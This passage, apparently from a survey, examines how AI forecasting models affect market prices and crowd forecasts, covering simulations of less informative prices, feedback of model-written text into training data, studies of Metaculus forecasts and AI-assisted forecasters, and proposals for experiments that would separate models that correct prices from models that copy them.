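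In one of Shimao's simulated markets, prices revealed private news about 16% less precisely after advanced AI arrived and investors retrained their models. Investors who had not upgraded also contributed to this loss of precision, because they retrained on prices that other investors' AI had changed.

In a related calculation, the spread of advanced AI also made prices more useful to people who could do only simple analysis. They learned about 36% more from the price because it now contained analysis they couldn't do themselves. The information in the price beyond the most advanced public analysis fell by about 13%. A weak model would therefore have more reason to follow the price, while a strong one would learn less from it.

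Nearly all of this evidence comes from theory and simulation. In a small test with real language models, Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol the same financial data on 50 cases and varied a private research estimate. The newer model's forecasts moved about 6% less in response. This result agrees with the theory, but it doesn't show that any real market has become less informative.

### Feedback into text and outcomes

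Model-written text can strengthen a majority view in the next model's training data. Suppose 60% of what people write on a question gives the popular answer, and models write half of all new text. Models that sample at a temperature of 1 give the popular answer 60% of the time, so its share stays the same. Models that always give the most likely answer raise the share to 80%. At a temperature of 0.5, the popular answer's share climbs to 75% over successive generations. Each generation would make the informed minority harder to find, even without new evidence against it.

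Training on outcomes offers some protection, because a strike either happens or doesn't, whatever people have written about it. This protection is weaker if models also act as oracles that record the outcomes. A model misled by popular reports could record the wrong outcome, and training would teach other models the mistake as the right answer.

### Does AI advice make people's forecasts more alike?

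Advice can make every forecaster more accurate and still make the crowd's average less accurate. Suppose people's forecasts miss the true probability by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average of a huge crowd is exactly right. Everyone then sees an AI forecast that is 0.10 too high and moves halfway towards it. Each person's expected squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.0125, but the crowd's average is now 0.05 too high, and adding more people won't correct it.

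Spiro looked for such an effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out. The community's forecasts moved about 0.2 points towards the models' forecasts for every ten points of difference, after adjusting for the community's movement towards the right answer. The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so the study found no clear influence but could easily have missed a small one. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when few people can have been using ChatGPT to forecast.

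Spiro found no decrease in the variance of community forecasts either. But that test used only the median forecast for each question, so it can't show whether individual forecasters' predictions had become more alike.

Experiments that give people an AI assistant provide more direct evidence. In a preregistered experiment described in the survey, Schoenegger and colleagues found that assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant's instructions made it overconfident. They found no consistent sign that the assistants reduced the diversity of forecasts enough to harm the crowd's accuracy. But the assistants were early models, and people may defer more to a model if they know it forecasts as well as a professional.

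### Will skilled models correct the price?

Traders can make money by using a model to find and correct errors in prices, so markets reward traders whose models disagree with the consensus for good reasons. Some models can do this. Alur and colleagues combined busy markets' prices with their system's forecasts, and the result was more accurate than the prices alone.

Markets also penalise shared mistakes. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, models that control 40% of the money all put it at 70%, and everyone else is right. If the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, it will be 58 cents. The models' owners pay that for shares worth 50 cents on average, so they lose eight cents a share to the other traders. Over many questions, money moves away from the mistaken models and their influence shrinks. But this only works if some traders with money don't share the error, and it is slow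 when contracts take years to resolve.

The reward for correcting prices may also shrink as more traders use AI. In an experiment where neural networks traded with one another, Shimao found that the benefit of upgrading to a stronger model fell by 44% as adoption spread. The benefit stayed positive, so traders still had some reason to look for errors.

Many current models would hardly change a price in either direction. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of ForecastBench forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. Models that do trade may be trading partly on other people's opinions. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models trading on Kalshi and Polymarket can search for existing forecasts and expert analysis before they buy. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI agents traded in artificial markets, and prices were noticeably wrong on average even in the easy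 design, mostly because a few markets crashed.

Repeating Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment in markets with and without AI traders would show whether the traders correct prices or copy them. The traders would be lowering *s* in the formula above if random shocks faded faster with them present, and raising it if the shocks lasted longer.

That experiment would miss errors that the models and the crowd share, since nobody would trade against them. Finding those errors requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. A forecasting site could show an AI forecast on half of its questions, chosen at random, and record each person's forecast before and after seeing it. If both the individual forecasts and their average became more accurate, the models would be adding information. If the individual forecasts improved but their average got worse, the models would be spreading a shared error. Spiro estimates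 that detecting an influence as small as the one in the Metaculus data would take about 500 questions.
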